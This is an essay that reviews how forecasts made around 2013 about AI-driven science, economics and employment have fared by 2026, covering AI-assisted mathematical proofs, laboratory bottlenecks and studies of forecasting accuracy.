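| Month in 2026 | Problem | How it fell |
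|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture (Erdős, 1946) | An OpenAI model disproved it |
| July | Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample that Claude had helped him find |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | An OpenAI system solved it |
| October | Local smoothing conjecture (1991) | OpenAI's models proved it |
| November | Riemann hypothesis (1859) | Alpöge proved it with Claude |
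| November | Minimum spanning trees in linear time | Three computer scientists published an algorithm whose main ideas came from an OpenAI model |

The local smoothing conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus. Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 that extreme focusing lasts only a short time, so waves are usually much less concentrated than in the worst case. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, mathematicians proved this in two dimensions in 2019. In 2025 they settled the three-dimensional case of the related Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models produced a proof of local smoothing in every dimension, using a new auxiliary differential equation. Local smoothing implies both the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, another central conjecture of analysis.

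The minimum spanning tree problem is closer to everyday problems. Given a set of towns and the cost of a cable between each pair, the task is to connect them all as cheaply as possible. Computer scientists wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one in November. It matters mainly as theory, because the best earlier method was slower by a factor that grows so slowly it makes almost no difference in practice. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on the problem.

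The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out, involved more human direction. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, says he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Few people expected a proof so soon. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles had recently guessed that one might come with AI's help in 2050.

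Announcements are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds, because companies rarely announce failures or disclose how much computing they used. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this problem by giving five AI systems the same 68 unsolved Erdős problems, with no human guidance and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 percent), and the other systems solved none. That is a low rate, but Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty and interest, and OpenAI and Anthropic presumably spend far more than $300 on a famous conjecture.

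Cowen's claim about production is true in 2026. If "soon" meant within ten years, it came true about three years late.

### Proofs that few people can read

Alpöge's proof is a near-perfect example of Cowen's second claim. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but abandoned it at more than 250,000 pages as an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

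Mathematicians nevertheless accept that the hypothesis is true. The day after the announcement, an independent group ran several different checking programs on the code and found every step valid. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that people are still needed, because experts must confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one. This is much less work than reading the proof, because they need to examine only the statement and the definitions behind it.

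AI also made this kind of checking practical. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or roughly 66 years of full-time work, to translate OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper into Lean. OpenAI did it in 17 hours, probably with many machines working in parallel. Cook's estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook, but even if it is ten times too high, people would have needed about 13,000 hours.

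Mathematicians have been much slower to understand machine-written proofs than to check them. On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of results, 372 by Aaronson's count and 706 by Williams's. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had tried to prove it for much of her career. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that she found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help and had to ask a model to assemble basic claims scattered through it. Writing only a day after the release, he said almost nobody had understood any of the proofs.

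OpenAI now treats explaining its results as separate work. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to study them. One of the October results disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. The experts OpenAI recruited to study it included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped propose the hypothesis. The spanning-tree authors described their role in much the same way, saying they verified the model's argument, then simplified and clarified it.

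Cowen's second claim was therefore right about the form in which many of these results arrive, but people can make some of them readable afterwards. The unit distance result used tools that mathematicians already knew, and experts soon wrote their own commentary on it. His related prediction that AI would produce work "so smart we will not be able to evaluate them as humans" has so far failed in mathematics. People can judge whether a proof is correct without following it, because the checking program works however clever the argument is. Laboratories can likewise test AlphaFold's predicted shapes, although nobody can trace how the network arrived at a particular one.

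### Amateurs

Liam Price, an American amateur, provides the best evidence for Cowen's third claim. In the spring of 2026 he gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the text of an Erdős problem, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The problem, from 1966, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The model returned a proof, and a Lean check later confirmed it. Heise online's *Creative solution* reports that Price did not know which problem he had solved. He occasionally gave the model Erdős's questions to see what it would return.

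In January 2026 Neel Somani, a software engineer, pasted a different Erdős problem into ChatGPT and had a solution after about 15 minutes. Price had earlier worked on Erdős problems with Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge.

Part of the explanation is that some of these problems were easier than they looked. Tao says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the experts who had tried Price's problem all made "a slight wrong turn at move one". Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which helps keep it unsolved. A model that can easily try many approaches can find what specialists passed over, and it makes little difference whether a professor or a hobbyist types in the question.

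That also limits what the cases prove. Price chose a problem and recognized that the answer looked promising, but specialists had to work out what the result meant. Amateurs could already contribute more than that without AI. In 2022 David Smith, a retired printing technician in Yorkshire, used simple software and paper shapes to find a tile that covers a plane without its pattern ever repeating, which mathematicians had sought for decades. He then brought in professional researchers to help prove that the pattern never repeats.

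Money may also matter more than it used to. A commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed out a website where the public contributes money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof that P ≠ NP, the biggest open problem in computer science. The most famous results of 2026 came from companies or their employees. Cowen's forecast of an amateur revival was partly right. Amateurs have solved real problems with AI, but the documented cases are few and nearly all in mathematics.

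### Economic research

The claim that machine learning would take over economic research has fared worst. Economists adopted it mainly as a measurement tool, using it to turn text and images into data, make predictions, and choose among hundreds of possible control variables. Frey and Osborne gathered experts to label 70 occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could use GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in every occupation, but they still chose the question, obtained the payroll records, and weighed the rival explanations themselves.

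*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, came closer to what Cowen had in mind. They trained an algorithm to predict from mugshots which defendants judges would jail before trial, and it found a strong pattern that known factors did not explain. People had to turn that pattern into a hypothesis that an economist could test. The researchers had software alter faces until the predicted risk of jail rose or fell, then asked people to describe the difference. The answers were that well-groomed defendants and those with heavier faces were less likely to go to jail.

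AI agents can now carry out some whole studies. The continually updated review of human-AI teams by Vaccaro and colleagues is an example, though it pools experiments that other people designed and ran.

Cowen returned to the subject in a 2026 monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. The title refers to marginalism, the practice of analyzing decisions by the effect of one more unit, which has shaped economics since the 1870s. He expects marginalism to dwindle as researchers rely on models that predict well without economic intuition behind them. He gives the example of language models, whose developers succeeded while mostly ignoring linguists.

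New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) objects that a system can perform well without helping anyone to understand the world. When questioned for the post, the chatbot that accompanies Cowen's monograph conceded that he sometimes blurs performance and understanding. It also described a more modest version of his argument, in which researchers use language models to run simulations and then build a readable theory from the results. A chatbot's paraphrase is weak evidence of what Cowen believes, but the monograph's title shows that in 2026 he still considered the AI revolution in economics "pending". His forecast was wrong if it was meant to come true within ten years, but it remains open if it had no deadline.

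### Laboratories

Mathematicians need little besides time to think, and Lean can check their answers, but most other scientists have to test their ideas with physical experiments. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists about how AI had changed their work. On average, the scientists estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

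Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. All these figures are the scientists' own estimates. Codreanu and colleagues recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Most of the team works for Google, which sells AI, though the finding that AI leaves a large part of the problem unsolved is not the most favorable one for the company.

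A standard formula for speeding up one part of a process shows why this matters. If desk work takes up a share *s* of a project and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI made desk work ten times faster, a mathematician whose project is all desk work would finish it ten times as fast. A biologist who spends half the project in the laboratory would finish only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant desk work would just double the biologist's speed.

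The microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some genetic elements that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system from Google. Within two days its top suggestion was his team's unpublished answer, that the elements attach themselves to tails taken from different viruses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* says this insight could have saved the team years. However, the team had already published part of the answer in 2023, in a paper showing that the elements take tails from viruses. Even if Co-Scientist had suggested the idea at the start, somebody would still have had to do the experiments that showed it was right.

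Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes thousands of AI agents that analyzed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents identified possible biological mechanisms, which scientists now have to test. James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Robotic laboratories can also be too expensive for most researchers.

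Drug discovery is slower still, because it ends with tests on patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 71-patient trial reported in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost some. That is encouraging, but a drug needs much larger trials before doctors can rely on it, and AI does little to shorten the months spent observing patients.

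Scientists still use AI mostly as an assistant in everyday research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer. The sample covers only members of a special plan for researchers, and Liao and colleagues all work for OpenAI, but the findings fit the Google survey.

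### The methods that worked

The machines that eventually produced science worked very differently from Adam. King's team gave Adam explicit rules about yeast, and it recorded its reasoning in formal logic that a biologist could inspect. AlphaFold and the language models instead learned from huge collections of examples, which became practical as computing power grew. Machine science started with protein shapes and pure mathematics, and few people can follow it, whereas someone reasoning from Adam in 2013 would have expected it to start in the laboratory and be easy to follow.

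Eureqa had given an early hint of the second problem. The biologist Gürol Süel used it on measurements from bacteria and got an equation that fitted them well, but neither he nor Lipson could explain what it meant. Eureqa's method has lasted better than Adam's. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, also generate many candidates, score them automatically and improve the best, but they use a language model to write the candidates.

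Evans and Rzhetsky came closest to predicting what happened outside mathematics. Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses by connecting scattered findings in the literature, much as they expected, although it learned from text instead of working through a database of extracted facts. They also correctly predicted that hypotheses would become plentiful, which partly explains the backlog that Codreanu and colleagues found.

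Cowen's forecasts probably owed more to chess than to any of these prototypes. In 2013, chess engines already made moves that grandmasters could not explain, and the result of the game showed whether the moves were good. Chess is a good model for mathematics, though it was a misleading one for most office work. Lean can check a program's proofs quickly and reliably, just as the result of a game tests a chess engine's moves. A forecaster in 2013 who had ranked the sciences by how easily their results could be checked this way would have put mathematics near the top and medicine near the bottom.

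## How well different forecasting methods have done

The forecasts of around 2013 are a small sample, and most combined several kinds of reasoning, so grading them can't settle which methods work best. Researchers have also graded much larger collections of older forecasts, some made as early as the 1890s.

### Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45 percent were accurate by this standard, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from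 "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016).

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent were correct in computers and communication, but no more than about 50 percent were correct in any of the other eight fields, which included health, aerospace, defense and materials. The panel's favorite forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and its least favorite included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

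Albright's explanation was that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. He advised forecasters to look for other trends of this kind. But the economist John Kay pointed out that someone who had extended mid-1960s trends in transport, materials and medicine would have expected far more progress than happened. So a forecaster also needs a reason to think a trend will last.

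Kahn and Wiener were far too confident in their list of 100 innovations. They wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on it. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between 1/6 and 5/6. From this, Muehlhauser inferred that they gave each of the first hundred more than an 83 percent chance.

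It is hard to say how good 45 percent is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. Judges disagreed most about vaguely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, thought the panel's result looked low, so he graded the list himself. He judged 49 percent of the forecasts correct and another 25 percent close. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied stricter rules to a different set of statements from the same book and counted 12 successes out of 32, or 38 percent. These results are reasonably close, but lower than the roughly 67 percent that Hines and his colleagues had found when they graded their own forecasts.

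### Kurzweil and other futurists

The gap between a forecaster's own grades and outside grades is much wider for Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularized the idea that technology improves at an accelerating rate. By his own count, 115 of his 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were off by only a year or two, which together make 86 percent.

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into about 170 statements and asked volunteers to grade each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. They rated slightly less than a third plainly true and about a third plainly false. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts for 2019, and volunteers rated about half of those plainly false.

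The volunteers' score depends partly on how Armstrong divided the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and then that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first statement was false and the second trivially true, so Kurzweil got one out of two for a single wrong idea about roads. Some volunteers may also not have known about products that already existed.

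In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu used a stricter standard, counting a forecast as correct only if it had come true as written. He took futurists from a list on Wikipedia, then added a few people he remembered as good forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecasts graded | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of a 1997 book | 3% |
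| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | A 1998 book | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Nine forecasts from 2004, mostly for the next 5 to 10 years | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 bets, by his own count | 100% |

Luu concluded that accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes, while inaccurate ones applied one big idea to everything. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual increase in the United States was about 0.2 years per year.

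The comparison gives some support to Luu's conclusion but can't prove it. He picked Yegge and Caplan because he already knew they had done well, and Yegge's forecasts covered a shorter period than most of the others. Caplan mainly bets against other people's rash claims, which is a good way to win but, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, gives little warning of a big change.

### Trends against expert opinion

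When a study compares methods across hundreds of forecasts, its results depend less on who the forecaster is. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used about 300 forecasts from a project for the US Defense Department. They recorded nine features of each forecast, including its method, horizon and subject, and checked whether and when the predicted event happened. Only method and horizon made a significant difference. Quantitative forecasts did better than judgement-based ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

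Researchers on the same project later expanded the collection to 2,279 forecasts but could check only 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They had to leave out vague forecasts, so the results cover only forecasters who made specific predictions.

Mullins, who had worked on both studies, then tested forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted interval, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. She calculated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time.

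| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Mullins's test can't support her conclusion that every method beat random guessing. It only checked whether a method did significantly worse than the 21 percent expected from guessing. Expert opinion did worse than that, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so she counted it as beating guessing.

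The table also exaggerates the difference between methods, because different methods were used for different subjects. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study. About half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly. Experts did not show the advantage that Fye and colleagues had found. Only about a third of the events experts predicted happened, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from quantitative trends. Economic forecasts succeeded 18 percent of the time, the lowest rate for any subject.

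Older evidence also suggests that expertise matters less than one might expect. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American forecasts he studied had come true or were on their way to it, and that technical experts did hardly better than anyone else. But Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, judged that military forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 were quite accurate. Armies plan and pay for equipment decades ahead, which probably makes it easier to predict.

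### Extrapolating computing power

The trend that forecasters extended most often around 2013 was the growth of computing power. In 1999 Kurzweil estimated the capacity of the human brain by multiplying its number of neurons, the connections per neuron and the calculations per connection each second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this level around 2019. He thought that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from conversation alone whether the other party is human.

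In "Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please Don't Fire Us?", a 2013 article in *Mother Jones*, the journalist Kevin Drum imagined filling Lake Michigan. Someone pours in one fluid ounce of water in 1940 and doubles the total every 18 months. The lake holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ ounces, and Drum took the brain's capacity in calculations per second to be roughly the same number:

log₂(1.6 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 57 doublings

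57 × 1.5 years ≈ 86 years, so the lake is full in about 2026

Drum compared the growth of computing power to a lake filling with water, and predicted that the lake would be full, with computers matching the processing power of the human brain, around 2025. He thought few people expected much from AI because the lake would have been only a thousandth full fifteen years earlier.

The forecast depends much more on how fast computing power doubles than on the estimate of the brain's power. If the brain were ten times as powerful as estimated, computers would need 3.3 more doublings to match it, or five more years at 18 months per doubling. In 2013, $1,000 bought a graphics card that could do roughly 5 × 10¹² calculations per second, 12 doublings short of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. At 18 months per doubling, a $1,000 card would match the brain in 2031, but at 30 months, which is closer to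 the actual pace, it would take until 2043.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was wrong, because in 2019 a card at that price had roughly a thousandth of the power he expected. If the largest machines count, Drum's threshold was reached early, when a supercomputer passed 10¹⁷ calculations per second in 2018.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, used the growth of computing power too, but he also considered how learning algorithms might improve. In December 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast for human-level AI had not changed. He gave 2025 as the most likely year, but his mean was later, at 2028, because he thought a long delay was more likely than a very early arrival.

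In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers and theorists when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". About 170 of the 550 people they invited replied. The median dates were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. Among the 29 highly cited AI researchers who replied, the median date for an even chance was 2050.

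For work done on a screen, Kurzweil and Legg look much closer to being right than the survey does. By late 2026 AI had proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. In a 2025 Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on a much stricter version of the test, with two-hour interviews and a deadline of 2029. Most professions involve some physical work, and robots still compete with people on cost in very few tasks. Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts are still open but in a strong position.

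Kurzweil's reasoning was less accurate than his date. He expected hardware to become cheap and brain scans to show programmers how to write the software. Instead, companies trained language models on enormous amounts of text, and because hardware prices fell more slowly than he expected, they spent billions of dollars on chips. His general idea that more computing power would bring more intelligence was right, and most of the experts gave it too little weight in 2013.

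### From capability to jobs

Knowing exactly when human-level AI will arrive would help little in predicting when people will lose their jobs. Drum expected machines to take jobs steadily over the following few decades, and he saw early signs of this in the falling share of adults with jobs and the falling share of income going to workers. The share of adults with jobs has since risen slightly, while workers' share of income has fallen to a record low. It is too early to judge his forecast for jobs.

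AI researchers expect full automation to take decades, but their forecasts depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and when they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be much closer. A year earlier, the forecast for all tasks had been about 2060.

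A review by the research group Epoch AI found that most studies of automation give only relative scores, and that only surveys include dates. In one such survey, from 2018, attendees at machine learning conferences typically thought that machines could already do about 20 percent of human tasks and would be able to do about 60 percent by 2028. Individual answers for 2028 ranged from 10 to 100 percent. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that machines can reach about 80 percent of job tasks, which is higher than the typical survey answer for 2028, although the two figures use different definitions.

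Wise had found the same weakness in forecasts from before 1940, which were significantly less accurate about the effects of technologies than about the technologies themselves. Kay's example from Kahn and Wiener's list is the automated grocery store, which he thought was feasible but not something customers wanted.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions with probabilities, so organizers can compare people fairly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to answer 172 questions, including some about AI. Some participants were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers.

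Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

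The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models improved all four results at once, so it is fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake about the speed of progress than four separate ones. The superforecasters' mistake was larger. If the outcomes had been independent, their probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts.

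The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their mistake about AI therefore doesn't seem to come from a general habit of expecting too little change.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. As individuals, neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend formula. Fye and colleagues found something similar, though simple formulas had an advantage on these 38 questions because many concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

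People who did well on the first 38 short-range questions held much the same range of views about the risks of the coming century as people who did badly. So far, short-range accuracy has not shown whose long-range forecasts to trust, which organizers had hoped it would.

### Dated questions about jobs

On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, anyone can predict how US employment will change from its 2025 level. The median forecast is that it will be 1 percent higher in 2027, 0.5 percent lower in 2030 and 4 percent lower in 2035.

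Metaculus avoids several of the problems that make the 2013 forecasts hard to grade. Each question has a date, and Metaculus will settle questions about single occupations using a specified Bureau of Labor Statistics survey. If the government reclassifies occupations, as it did in 2018, Metaculus will convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories. Forecasters give probabilities for the full range of outcomes, so the site can score their confidence as well as their best guess. Five professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selected for their records, must also explain their reasoning.

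One of the published explanations uses the decline of photographic process workers as a base rate. Their employment took five years to fall by half after 2010, even though digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete. Forecasters also depart from exposure scores where they expect adoption to differ from what the scores suggest. They predict only a mild decline for teachers, whose work scores as highly exposed to AI, because they expect parents and schools to want a person in the classroom. They expect robots to start displacing warehouse workers by 2035, although those jobs have low exposure scores.

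The headline figures in Metaculus's hub don't separate the effect of AI from that of a recession or an aging population. Metaculus also asks forecasters what employment would be if AI stopped improving at roughly its 2026 level. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much of the change forecasters attribute to further AI progress. Nobody will be able to check the second forecast unless AI does stop improving.

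Metaculus says these questions run longer than most in its track record, so its past accuracy is only a rough guide. It uses the Bureau's projections, which show employment growing by about 3 percent over a decade, as a baseline for a future with little or no AI. The median Metaculus forecast for 2035 is about 7 percentage points lower, a difference of roughly 11 million jobs.
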